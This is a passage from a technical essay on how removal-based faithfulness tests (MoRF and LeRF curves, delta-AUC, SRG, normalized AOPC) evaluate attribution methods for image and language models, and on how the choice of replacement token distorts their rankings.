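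In its tests of vision-language models, *Tracing the Evidence* replaces removed question words with padding tokens. Its main model is from the Qwen family, whose default padding token is also the end-of-document marker. To remove an image token, the same test blurs the token's region of the image and runs the blurred image through the model's image encoder again.

When the test ranks words and image patches together, one curve includes the effects of both replacing words with the unknown token and blurring patches. Suppose a word and a patch each add 4 to the model score, but blurring the patch lowers the score by only 2 because its rough shapes remain visible. The ranking with the highest delta-AUC then puts the word first, even though both contribute equally. The test is therefore likely to understate the importance of image patches.

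This makes one of the results in *Tracing the Evidence* more convincing. The paper argues that existing methods rank image patches too low, and its method, VTRACE, rescales the image scores to correct this. In an ablation, the rescaling raised insertion minus deletion from 0.402 to 0.423. The gain is small, but the test probably favors ranking image patches lower.

### How often the edited text is out of distribution

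Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, changed what replaced the removed words while keeping the model, texts and attributions the same. They studied two versions of Gemma-2b, an autoregressive language model, meaning it generates text by predicting one token at a time. One version was fine-tuned to classify the texts in the experiment, and the other was the general instruction-following model.

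Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh took sentences from SST-2, a collection of film review sentences, and replaced the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the tokens. They measured how unusual the edited texts were by the likelihood that Gemma gave them. A text counted as out of distribution if it was less likely than 99% of 200 original sentences, so about 1% of intact sentences should fail the test. They averaged the results over the five levels, and the table gives the range over three attribution methods: gradient size, leave-one-out and Kernel SHAP. The editors in the last three rows are language models that fill the gaps with new words.

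| Replacement | Out of distribution, fine-tuned model | Out of distribution, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| UNK | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Attention mask | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Cutting out | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Editor: Pythia-1.4B | 0.7–1.3% | 1.4–1.7% |
| Editor: Pythia-2.8B | 0.4–0.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Editor: GPT-J-6B | 0.7–2.0% | 6.4–10.9% |

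For the instruction-tuned model, UNK makes almost every text unusual, even when it replaces few tokens. The average failure rate of 97.3% means that at least 86% of texts failed the test with only a tenth of their tokens replaced, even if every text failed at the four higher levels. In a single sentence, a tenth is often two or three tokens.

UNK almost never appears in ordinary text, so Gemma gives it a very low probability wherever it occurs, and one or two could be enough to push a sentence over the threshold. The 97% figure therefore doesn't mean that the classification was wrong that often. The measure reflects how improbable the placeholder itself is, but it doesn't show how much that improbability affects the model score, which is what matters for a removal curve.

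UNK causes a large distribution shift consistently, but the shift from cutting tokens out depends on the attribution method. In the row for cutting out, with the same model, 19.9% of the texts were out of distribution when the gradient chose the tokens, and 81.4% when Kernel SHAP did. Two attribution methods can therefore face very different amounts of distribution shift in a test with identical settings.

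The near-zero figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. That model supplies the likelihoods, so a figure of 0% may only mean that it no longer detects unusual text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to corrupted input. They cite Chen and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect unusual text.

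For every text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also ranked the attribution methods by how many tokens had to change before the model's prediction flipped. They checked whether the seven replacements gave the same ranking. For the fine-tuned model, the seven rankings agreed well. For the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed with each other, and the correlations involving UNK, the mask token, the attention mask and cutting tokens out were low.

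For a model fine-tuned on the task, the placeholder may matter little, however one interprets the likelihoods. For a general-purpose model, the kind most people now use, replacing UNK with another placeholder can change which attribution method ranks first. Although the experiment used one small model and counted flipped predictions rather than measuring areas between curves, it is direct evidence of this effect.

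Hase, Xie and Bansal raised a broader objection to out-of-distribution text in 2021. As Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh summarise it, people expect an attribution to show which features drove the decision, given what the model learned in training. But on text unlike the training data, importance scores depend partly on the model's prior tendencies. The explanation may then accurately describe the model's behaviour on altered sentences, but readers will take it to describe normal behaviour. Hase and colleagues called such explanations socially misaligned.

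### Filling the gap with fluent text

The editors are part of an alternative test that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose for autoregressive models. The test uses counterfactuals, which are edited inputs that change the model's prediction.

To make an editor, they hid between 5% and 50% of the tokens in each training text at random. They then fine-tuned a language model to restore the original text from the remaining tokens and the text's label, such as "positive". The editor thus learned to fill gaps in a way that suits a given label. The test itself has four steps:

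1. Run the classifier on a text and compute an attribution for its prediction.
2. Hide the top-ranked 10% of the tokens.
3. Give the editor the gaps along with the classifier's second choice of label, and have it fill them in.
4. If the classifier's prediction hasn't flipped, hide another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The result is the average percentage of tokens that the editor had to replace, and lower is better. These are the results on 200 film-review sentences with the Pythia-1.4B editor:

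| Attribution method | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Random | 44.6% | 44.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |

The scores range only from 10% to 50%, and a text that never flips counts as 50%. Random selection scores about 45%, so the editor often failed to flip the text even when it could change half of the sentence. This makes the methods hard to tell apart, especially on the instruction-tuned model. On a set of news articles, random selection beat every attribution method on the instruction-tuned model with either Pythia editor.

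Integrated gradients may also have been at a disadvantage. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed it with five steps along the path, while researchers normally use dozens or hundreds, so its score is evidence about the five-step version.

The bigger difficulty is that the editor adds evidence as well as removing it. In the sentence "The cast is superb and the script is brilliant", if an attribution ranks "superb" and "brilliant" first, the editor can replace them with "awful" and "dull". If it ranks the two occurrences of "is" first, the editor can replace both with "isn't", which should also flip the prediction. Yet "is" contributed almost nothing to the original prediction, as replacing it with UNK would show. The counterfactual test therefore favors attributions that rank first the words whose replacement can change the prediction most, and these only partly overlap with the words that mattered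 to the original prediction.

This also complicates the comparison between replacements, because UNK only removes information, while an editor changes the text toward a particular label. When the two rank the attribution methods differently, the cause could be out-of-distribution text or this difference in goal. Agreement among the three editors isn't conclusive either, since they all had the same kind of training. The disagreement among the four plain replacements is stronger evidence, because all four only remove information.

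An editor that isn't given a target label wouldn't be steered toward adding evidence for one. ReAGent, one of the attribution methods that *Tracing the Evidence* compares, similarly replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a masked language model when it computes its scores. An experimenter could use such a model to fill each gap in several ways, average the scores of the model being tested, and build both a MoRF and a LeRF curve.

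However, the filler would then have the same weakness as image inpainting. In "The cast is ___ and the script is brilliant", the most plausible words for the gap are "great", "excellent" and the like. The model score would stay at 0.9, and "superb" would look irrelevant because a similar word can be predicted from the rest of the sentence. This may be the right result for measuring what "superb" adds to the rest of the sentence, but it is the wrong one for testing whether the model used the word.

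Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also acknowledge that generating the edits takes a lot of computation for long texts and that the editor may learn to exploit shortcuts in the classifier. Their test covers only the top of the ranking, so it has no equivalent of the LeRF curve and can't detect an attribution that ranks important words at the bottom.

### When the output is generated text

A classifier has one output to track, but a chatbot's answer may be hundreds of tokens long, and the experimenter has to decide whether to keep that answer fixed.

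*Tracing the Evidence* keeps the original response of up to 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, and tracks its likelihood. The model receives the earlier part of this response each time it predicts the next token. This makes the curves comparable from step to step, but the model can also use the response in place of the missing input. If the reasoning already states that there are two dogs in the picture, the model will give "two" a high probability as the final answer even after the dogs have been removed. The score falls mainly at the tokens that first state a fact from the input.

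Averaging over the response weakens the effect further. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and only five of them depend on the picture. Removing the picture lowers those five to 0.01 each. The length-normalised likelihood falls only from 0.9 to 0.72, although each of the five tokens is now 90 times less likely. Without length normalisation, the likelihood of the whole response would fall by a factor of about six billion, and a few such tokens would decide the result for the entire test set. *Tracing the Evidence* rescales each curve between its endpoints, which stretches a drop from 0.9 to 0.72 over the full range from 0 to 1. The rescaling also stretches any noise in the other 95 tokens.

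The other approach is to score only the tokens that matter. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, which uses AttnLRP to study errors in language models. They look for the first wrong token in the output and attribute the difference between its logit and that of a correct alternative. Four language models propose the first wrong token, and human annotators check the cases where at least two agree. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative must steer the model back toward a correct answer. The two logits must also differ by more than 1, partly because rounding inside the model can shift them by up to 0.5.

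Tan and colleagues use this difference as the quantity to explain, but it would also make a good model score for a removal test. A placeholder that lowers both logits by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged, so the score would exclude some of the general disruption. However, the test would only cover failures with a clean pair of tokens. Such a pair existed for 40.7% of the failures on a set of mathematics problems, but for only 17.0% on GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents. The excluded failures may well be the ones with more than one cause.

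Lan and colleagues let the answer change at each step. They couldn't replace removed words with an UNK token because their model, Llama 3.1, doesn't have one. Some attribution methods produce new scores for every generated token, but this test requires a single ranking, so Lan and colleagues typically average the scores over all the tokens of the answer. As a result, a word that was decisive for one token of a long answer can end up in the middle of the ranking.

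Their separate results for the two curves show how much the choice of score matters. This table gives the areas for AttnLRP, averaged over the removal of 0 to 20% of the passage, with the intact input at 1:

| Model score | LeRF area | MoRF area |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.005 | 0.915 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.962 | 0.752 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.932 | 0.609 |
| BLEU | 0.902 | 0.558 |

Hiding the least relevant tokens has no noticeable effect on the logit, but it lowers BLEU by 10%. BLEU counts shared words and phrases, so it falls when the model gives the same answer in different words, and one changed word early in an answer can alter everything after it. Semantic similarity falls by only 4%, which suggests that much of the loss in BLEU comes from rewording. Scores based on shared words also fall furthest when the most relevant tokens are hidden first (MoRF), so they produce the largest delta-AUC.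 They are sensitive, but some of the changes they pick up are in the wording and not in the answer itself.

Perplexity has a different problem in this set-up. Lan and colleagues describe it as the perplexity of the generated sequence. If they mean the new answer, generated after the words are replaced, a model that loses the relevant passage and confidently gives a wrong answer would still have low perplexity. Measuring the perplexity of the original answer would avoid this problem.

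### Which parts of the prompt to protect

Besides the evidence, a language model's prompt contains instructions, a question and the chat template, the special tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply. If the template is removed, the model may stop producing an answer at all, and that failure would not show which words of the evidence it used. *Tracing the Evidence* therefore removes tokens only from the image and the question, and leaves the template and the generated response alone. Lan and colleagues also keep the question and the instructions, and remove tokens only from the passage.

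Protected words stay in the input even after all the others are removed. One of the questions in Lan and colleagues' data asks in which country Normandy lies. Llama can probably answer that from its training. Hiding the word "France" in the passage would then barely change the answer, and an attribution that correctly gave it the highest score would look unfaithful. Running the model once with the whole passage hidden would identify such questions, because their scores would barely drop.

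Protecting the first token also limits what the test covers. Language models often direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and an attribution based on attention may give that token a high score. If the token is protected, the test ranks only the others and doesn't penalise the attribution for what may be its largest error.

### Testing text without replacing anything

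Some researchers avoid having to choose a placeholder by testing attributions on questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage. They check whether the attribution's top-ranked tokens fall inside the answer.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) tests text attributions without removing any tokens. The paper presents DynamicLRP, a version of LRP that works on many kinds of network without modification. It reports delta-AUC only for images, with blurred pixels as the replacement. DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on VGG16, against 1.69 for an existing LRP implementation and −0.002 for random scores, and 1.46 on a vision transformer, the same as AttnLRP. For text, the top-ranked token fell within the model's own answer for 97.5% of the questions with RoBERTa-large and 98.6% with Flan-T5-large. Because the text test removes nothing, the image results aren't evidence that DynamicLRP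 gets a high delta-AUC on text.

Testing whether an attribution finds the answer in a passage also measures plausibility more than faithfulness. A model may need other words to decide which part of the passage is the answer, and the test counts highlighting those words as a mistake.

Lan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same attributions and got opposite rankings of AtMan and attention rollout. AtMan ranked the answer's tokens much higher, scoring 0.315 against 0.147 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With all five model scores, it also did better on the MoRF curve but worse on the LeRF curve, and its delta-AUC was lower each time, although the margins of error overlap. With ROUGE-L, for example, hiding AtMan's least relevant tokens reduced the score to 0.838, while hiding those of attention rollout reduced it only to 0.906. AtMan was better at finding the answer, but it also put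 more of the other words that the model needed at the bottom of its ranking, which a test based only on the answer's tokens does not measure.

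## Does subtracting the curves cancel the effect of the replacement?

A replacement that disrupts the model tends to lower both curves. Subtracting one curve from the other removes this effect if the replacement lowers the model score by the same amount on both. On real networks, the amount often depends on which units are left, and then part of the effect remains. This limits the argument by Blücher and colleagues that the subtraction removes the disruption. They call delta-AUC symmetric relevance gain (SRG) and claim that it ranks attribution methods consistently whichever replacement the experimenter picks.

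### The case for SRG

Blücher and colleagues start from a contradiction. They ranked three attribution methods using two replacements, a patch from a random training photograph and inpainting by a diffusion model. (Saliency here is the size of the gradient.)

| Replacement | Order of removal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patch | MoRF | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
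| Training patch | LeRF | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion | MoRF | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion | LeRF | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Changing either the replacement or the curve is enough to move integrated gradients from first place to last, or back again.

To explain this, they measure the average area under the curve for a random ordering, which they call the R-OMS score, short for "reference out-of-model-scope". The score doesn't depend on any attribution. The higher it is, the more heavily a picture can be edited before the model stops recognising the original class.

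If $R$ is this area, each curve can be scored by its improvement on random:

$$\text{MoRF gain} = R - A_{\text{MoRF}}, \qquad \text{LeRF gain} = A_{\text{LeRF}} - R$$

Adding the two gains removes $R$ and leaves $A_{\text{LeRF}} - A_{\text{MoRF}}$, which is delta-AUC.

Blücher and colleagues track a probability, so both areas must lie between 0 and 1. If a harsh replacement gives an $R$ of 0.2, the MoRF gain can be at most 0.2 and the LeRF gain at most 0.8. If a gentle replacement gives an $R$ of 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. A higher $R$ therefore gives the MoRF curve more room to separate good attributions from bad ones and the LeRF curve less, but the two limits always add up to 1. The measurements are consistent with this. When the R-OMS was higher, the methods' MoRF curves were further apart (a correlation of 0.88) and their LeRF curves were closer together (−0.92).

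Any number in place of $R$ would also drop out of the sum, so this cancellation doesn't make the two remaining areas independent of the replacement. Rong and colleagues' fillers, for example, changed the delta-AUC of a single attribution fourfold. The limit of 1 is also often unreachable. If a network fails whenever any 20% of the picture is missing, the LeRF area can't exceed about 0.2, and neither can SRG.

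(Readers of the preprint may trip over one formula, which labels a higher MoRF area and a lower LeRF area as better. The paper's diagram has the labels the other way round, and the diagram is right, because both gains grow when the MoRF area is small and the LeRF area is large. The slip may come from the formula just before it, which adds up the scores with the leading features kept instead of removed.)

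### Forty set-ups

The stronger evidence for SRG is experimental. Blücher and colleagues tested 40 set-ups, combining five replacements, four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and two ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. The replacements were the mean colour, a training patch, a colour drawn from the picture, interpolation from the surrounding pixels, and diffusion inpainting. In each set-up, they used 100 ImageNet photographs to rank a random ordering and six attribution methods: LRP, integrated gradients, saliency, input × gradient (the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value), and noise-averaged versions of integrated gradients and saliency.

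| | MoRF | LeRF | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different rankings across the 40 set-ups | 17 | 23 | 7 |
| Variance of LRP's gain | 0.0110 | 0.0128 | 0.0005 |
| Standard deviation of LRP's gain | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.022 |

The seven SRG rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods, while the single curves disagreed about which method was best.

The sum of LRP's two gains has a much smaller variance than the gains themselves, which is possible only if they move in opposite directions. The variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between them. As the argument about limits predicts, a change of set-up that raised one gain lowered the other by nearly the same amount, so the two changes mostly cancelled in the sum.

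A standard deviation of 0.022 is smaller than some of the gaps between methods, but not all of them. In the set-up with interpolation and 25 superpixels, LRP scored 0.35, noise-averaged saliency 0.30, plain saliency 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23. If the other methods vary about as much as LRP, LRP should still score higher than noise-averaged saliency in most set-ups, but plain saliency may not stay ahead of integrated gradients.

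The experiment covers two versions of one convolutional network. All six methods use the network's gradients or internal layers, so unlike LIME and Shapley values, they don't replace features to compute attributions.

### Which choice matters most

Blücher and colleagues also measured how much R-OMS varies with each choice the experimenter makes. The replacement had the most influence, with a typical variation of 0.188, followed by the number of superpixels (0.074), the network (0.055) and the shape of the superpixels (0.037).

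Those figures describe R-OMS. Blücher and colleagues also tested how well each choice predicts whether a set-up gives the most common ranking. For the MoRF order, the replacement and the number of superpixels predicted this equally well, each with a correlation of 0.57. For the LeRF order, the number of superpixels was the better predictor, at 0.53 against 0.41. The comparison favours the replacement, because the five replacements have no natural order and the researchers reported the best correlation over all possible orders. An experimenter who tries several replacements but only one number of superpixels has therefore left out a choice that matters about as much to the ranking.

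The effect of a replacement also depends on the size of the superpixels and on how the network was trained. Flat colours and training patches did less damage when the superpixels were large, but inpainting did less when they were small, because small gaps are easier to fill convincingly. One of the two ResNets often recognised the right class in pictures that were mostly flat colour, and the other didn't. According to Blücher and colleagues, heavy image augmentation during training had taught the first network to ignore blank patches.

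Diffusion inpainting had the highest R-OMS throughout. On a vision transformer, its curve closely matched the one produced by dropping tokens, which Blücher and colleagues consider an argument for using inpainting. But R-OMS also rises when inpainting puts the removed evidence back. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An inpainting model fills a gap in the snow with more snow, and may also paint snow over the dog.

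### What cancels and what doesn't

Suppose a model's score is the sum of the contributions of four tokens, 3, 1, 0 and 0, and an attribution ranks the tokens correctly. The table compares three kinds of placeholder. The first has no effect of its own. The second lowers the score by 0.5 each time it appears. The third also lowers the score by 0.5 when it appears once, but the model outputs a default score of −2 when the text contains two or more placeholders.

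| Placeholder | Curve | Scores | Area | Delta-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | MoRF | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | |
| | LeRF | 4, 4, 4, 3, 0 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 each | MoRF | 4, 0.5, −1, −1.5, −2 | −0.25 | |
| | LeRF | 4, 3.5, 3, 1.5, −2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Default after two | MoRF | 4, 0.5, −2, −2, −2 | −0.625 | |
| | LeRF | 4, 3.5, −2, −2, −2 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

The steady penalty lowers both areas by 1, so subtracting them cancels it. At every step, both orderings have inserted the same number of placeholders, and each placeholder lowers the curve by the same amount wherever it is. The random ordering's area also drops by 1, from 2 to 1, so comparing the MoRF curve with the random one would remove the penalty without a LeRF curve.

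Subtracting the curves doesn't cancel the effect of the default score, because that score lowers the LeRF curve more than the MoRF curve. After two replacements, the LeRF text still has both useful tokens, together worth 4, but they no longer affect the model's output. The MoRF text has lost both tokens. Delta-AUC falls from 2.5 to 0.75 even though the attribution and the contributions are unchanged.

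The collapse also hides mistakes. An attribution that ranks one of the worthless tokens ahead of the token worth 1 scores 2.0 with either of the first two placeholders, which is below the correct ranking's score. With the third placeholder, both score 0.75 because only the first removal on each curve makes a difference.

Even a constant placeholder effect can fail to cancel if the experimenter tracks probabilities. Suppose that at some step the logit is 3 on the LeRF curve and −3 on the MoRF curve, or probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. A placeholder effect that lowers both logits by 2 reduces the first probability to 0.73 and the second to 0.01. The gap between the logits is still 6, but the gap between the probabilities shrinks from 0.91 to 0.72 because the MoRF probability was already near zero and could not fall much further.

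A replacement can also change how much each unit contributes, even in a linear model. For example, a model might score a two-pixel image by adding the brightness of the first pixel to twice the brightness of the second. If the pixels have brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.5, they contribute 0.8 and 1.0 compared with black (0), so an attribution that ranks the second pixel first is correct and has a delta-AUC of 0.1. Compared with mid-grey (0.5), they contribute 0.3 and 0, because the second pixel is already mid-grey. The same attribution then has a delta-AUC of −0.15, the worst possible value for this image.

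Both calculations are correct. Replacing pixels with black measures something different from replacing them with grey, so an attribution that is right for one replacement can be wrong for the other. Subtracting the curves can't fix this, because the two replacements rank the pixels' contributions differently.

Picard and colleagues show that for linear models, the best ranking of the pixels depends on the replacement. If the replacement is black, ranking by gradient × input gives the best possible curves, and integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE give the same ranking. If the experimenter adds random noise to the pixels instead, only the model's weights matter, and Picard and colleagues conclude that saliency is optimal. That ranking looks reversed. Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it brightens pixels, and brightening a pixel with a positive weight raises the score. The lowest MoRF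 curve therefore comes from starting with the smallest weight, whereas saliency starts with the largest. Even with this correction, the best ranking still depends on the replacement.

### Attributions that use the same replacement as the test

Computing Shapley values for an image also requires a replacement for the removed features, so an experimenter can use the same one as in the removal test. Blücher and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four replacements on a ResNet-50 with 25 superpixels. They left out diffusion because it takes too long to compute. The table gives the change in SRG, in thousandths, compared with the matching replacement.

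| Replacement in the Shapley values | Test: mean colour | Test: training patch | Test: colour from the picture | Test: interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | −65.2 | −6.6 | −70.1 |
| Training patch | −1.0 | 0 | +1.5 | −47.6 |
| Colour from the picture | −10.6 | −60.9 | 0 | −62.1 |
| Interpolation | −43.5 | −72.4 | −35.8 | 0 |

The matching replacement was best in three of the four tests and a negligible 0.0015 behind the best in the fourth. Matching improved SRG by up to 0.07, so SRG still depends on the replacement.

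Blücher and colleagues find the result reassuring. In the test with interpolation, Shapley values still scored 0.40 with the worst mismatch, ahead of LRP at 0.35 and PredDiff, a form of leave-one-out, at 0.33. The choice of replacement didn't decide that comparison, but it could easily decide a closer one, because its effect of 0.07 is larger than the 0.05 gap between the mismatched Shapley values and LRP. A fair comparison of two methods that work by removing features would use the same replacement for both, or test each with several.

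### Ten replacements and twelve methods

Picard and colleagues tested SRG more broadly and got a different result. They computed 14,000 explanations for a ResNet-50, using 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements. The ranking of the methods still changed with the replacement, and they conclude that SRG is as unstable as deletion and insertion.

The paper presents this as a chart of rankings, with no variance or count to compare with the 7, 17 and 23 from the 40 set-ups. Even a count wouldn't be directly comparable, because twelve methods have far more possible orders than six, and a larger group is likely to include more near-ties. "As unstable as deletion and insertion" is also vague, since the paper reports elsewhere that insertion rankings are much more stable than deletion rankings.

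Picard and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the choice of replacements. They used the drop in the network's logits to measure how much information each replacement removes. To measure how far it moves the picture from the training data, they used the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Replacements that removed more information also moved the picture further from the training data. They think the 40 set-ups included only replacements that did relatively little of either.

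That may be part of the answer, but it can't be all of it, because the mean colour is among the replacements in both experiments and the training patches in the 40 set-ups were harsh enough to give a low R-OMS. Picard and colleagues also track logits, so the areas are not bounded by 0 and 1, and one gain need not fall as the other rises. Rerunning their experiment with probabilities would show how much this matters.

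They also give a reason to expect the replacement to affect the two curves differently. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution pictures, while most of the deletion score came from pictures that were still fairly normal. Insertion corresponds to the LeRF curve, so the two areas in the subtraction depend on how the network behaves on different kinds of picture.

As a remedy, they optimise a separate replacement image for each network until the network's second-to-last layer outputs roughly zero, so that only the constants in the last layer affect the prediction. These images removed more information than the standard replacements while staying closer to the training data. They look different for every network, which fits the view that no single image is blank to all networks.

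### Rankings on other networks and data

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues present Meta-Rank, a benchmark that is partly relevant to this dispute. They ranked eight attribution methods on 13 combinations of a convolutional network and a data set, once for each removal order, for a total of 26 rankings. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8.

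| What changed between the two rankings | Strongly correlated pairs |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The data set | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order (MoRF or LeRF) | 0 of 9 |

Rankings from different stages of the same network's training, on the other hand, barely differed.

Duan and colleagues also report that earlier attempts at consistent evaluation do no better than simple baselines. However, they tested only ROAD, the filler that averages neighbouring pixels, and only on four of the 26 cases. They didn't test SRG, so Meta-Rank is not evidence against it. SRG also wouldn't have to remove all of this disagreement to be useful, because an attribution method may be more faithful on one network than on another, and a good test should then rank it differently. The finding that MoRF and LeRF never agree strongly is relevant to SRG, because it shows how much a result can depend on picking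 one curve.

Meta-Rank's own solution is to merge the rankings. For each pair of methods, it takes the share of cases in which one beat the other, regardless of the margin. It then converts these shares to log-odds and finds one score per method that fits all the pairs.

The merged ranking contradicts the SRG results. In Meta-Rank, input × gradient comes first of the eight methods and LRP fifth. In the SRG test with interpolation and 25 superpixels, LRP came first among the methods that score single pixels and input × gradient came last, with 0.05. The size of the removed units may explain part of the difference. Blücher and colleagues averaged the pixel scores within each superpixel, so positive and negative scores partly cancelled, and input × gradient rose to 0.19 when they used absolute values. Duan and colleagues removed individual pixels, without this averaging. They also used different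 networks and measured accuracy instead of a model score, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

A third set of results is closer to the SRG ranking. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Integrated gradients had the best deletion score (0.059) but came seventh on insertion, and seventh again when they kept the most-relevant-first order and switched to ROAD's filler. LRP wasn't first on either curve, but it had the largest difference between insertion and deletion (0.603 − 0.071 = 0.532). If both tests used the same filler, that difference is LRP's delta-AUC.

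There is much less evidence for text. Lan and colleagues adopted SRG for Llama 3.1-8B, and their random control scored −0.006 with ROUGE-L and 0.003 with perplexity, both within the margin of error of zero. This confirms that random attributions score about zero, but not that SRG is stable across ways of removing tokens, because they only blocked attention to them. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent of the 40 set-ups for a language model, with UNK, mask tokens, blocked attention and deletion applied to the same attributions. Such a test would be useful because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found low agreement between placeholders on an instruction-tuned Gemma, but their test had no LeRF curve and can't show whether adding one would have helped.

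## When does a higher delta-AUC not mean a better explanation?

Delta-AUC can mislead even when the replacement causes no trouble, because it depends on how the model spreads its evidence over the input as well as on how good the attribution is. Suppose a model adds up the contributions of four tokens, and an attribution gets every contribution exactly right. The intact input scores 4 in each of these cases:

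| Contributions of the four tokens | Delta-AUC of a perfect attribution |
|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0, −2 | 6 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2.5 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The two curves can only separate if some tokens matter more than others. When $k$ of $n$ tokens share a total of $S$ equally and the rest contribute nothing, a perfect attribution has a delta-AUC of $S(1-k/n)$. If two tokens in a four-token text contribute 2 each, adding 36 tokens that contribute nothing raises the delta-AUC from 2 to 3.8, even though the attribution is perfect in both cases.

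A poor attribution of one input can score higher than a perfect attribution of another. If one token out of forty contributes the whole 4 and the attribution ranks it fifth, delta-AUC is 3.1, compared with 2 for the perfect attribution of the four-word text.

The best reply is that all this affects every attribution method equally, as long as the methods explain the same model on the same inputs. That reply doesn't cover comparisons between models, which researchers also make, for instance to show that a new way of training makes a model easier to explain. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven studies in leading venues that compared models using the area over the perturbation curve.

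### Finding the highest and lowest possible scores

Edin and colleagues average the drop in the model's score over all the removal steps. They call this average comprehensiveness in the MoRF order and sufficiency in the LeRF order, and delta-AUC is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They then look for the highest and lowest average drop that any ordering could produce.

They illustrate the problem with four small models that all give the same input a score of 1. Two are linear. The other two each have one pair of features worth 0.7 and another worth 0.3. In the OR model, a pair counts when at least one of its features is present, and in the AND model, only when both are. The last column gives the highest delta-AUC that any ranking can reach, computed from the same models.

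| Model | Highest average drop | Lowest average drop | Highest delta-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Linear: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Pairs, OR | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.20 |
| Pairs, AND | 0.925 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The OR and AND models can't be compared on a single curve, because the lowest possible drop for AND is larger than the highest possible drop for OR. Delta-AUC removes this difference because both models have the same Shapley values and their features interact only in pairs. It doesn't remove the difference between the two linear models, which comes from how the evidence is spread.

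To put models on the same scale, Edin and colleagues subtract the lowest possible drop from the measured one and divide by the difference between the highest and lowest possible drops. The result, Normalized AOPC, runs from 0 to 1 for every model and input.

For short texts, they find the limits by trying every ordering. Twelve tokens have 479 million orderings, but a program that stores its results needs only 4,096 model runs, one for each different text that removing tokens can produce. For longer texts, they use beam search, which builds an ordering one token at a time. At each step, it tries every next token and keeps the few partial orderings with the largest total drop so far. A second search keeps those with the smallest total drop.

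Keeping five orderings was enough on most data sets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000. With five orderings, a BERT model took about a minute on a 100-token text and ten minutes on a 512-token text. At that rate, 1,000 of the 512-token texts would take a week on one GPU.

The limits differed widely between real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible average drop was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the limit for the RoBERTa model but only about a third of the limit for the BERT model.

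Edin and colleagues then compared the rankings before and after normalisation, using twelve models, eight attribution methods and five data sets. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the order didn't change.

| Data set (longer texts) | Order of models, MoRF | Order of models, LeRF | Order of methods, MoRF | Order of methods, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
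| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mostly changes the ranking of the models and has little effect on the ranking of the attribution methods. Edin and colleagues call this pattern consistent across the data sets, which is slightly too strong, because on SNLI the LeRF order of the models didn't change and the order of the methods did. They also conclude that a researcher comparing methods on one model can probably skip normalisation. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but with correlations of 0.81 and 0.83, normalisation could still reverse the order of two methods with close scores.

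The effect was larger on short texts. Edin and colleagues suspect that models use only a few words of a long text, so that most removals change nothing. This fits the formula above, because when $k$ is small compared with $n$, the best possible delta-AUC is close to $S$ for any model and there is little to correct.

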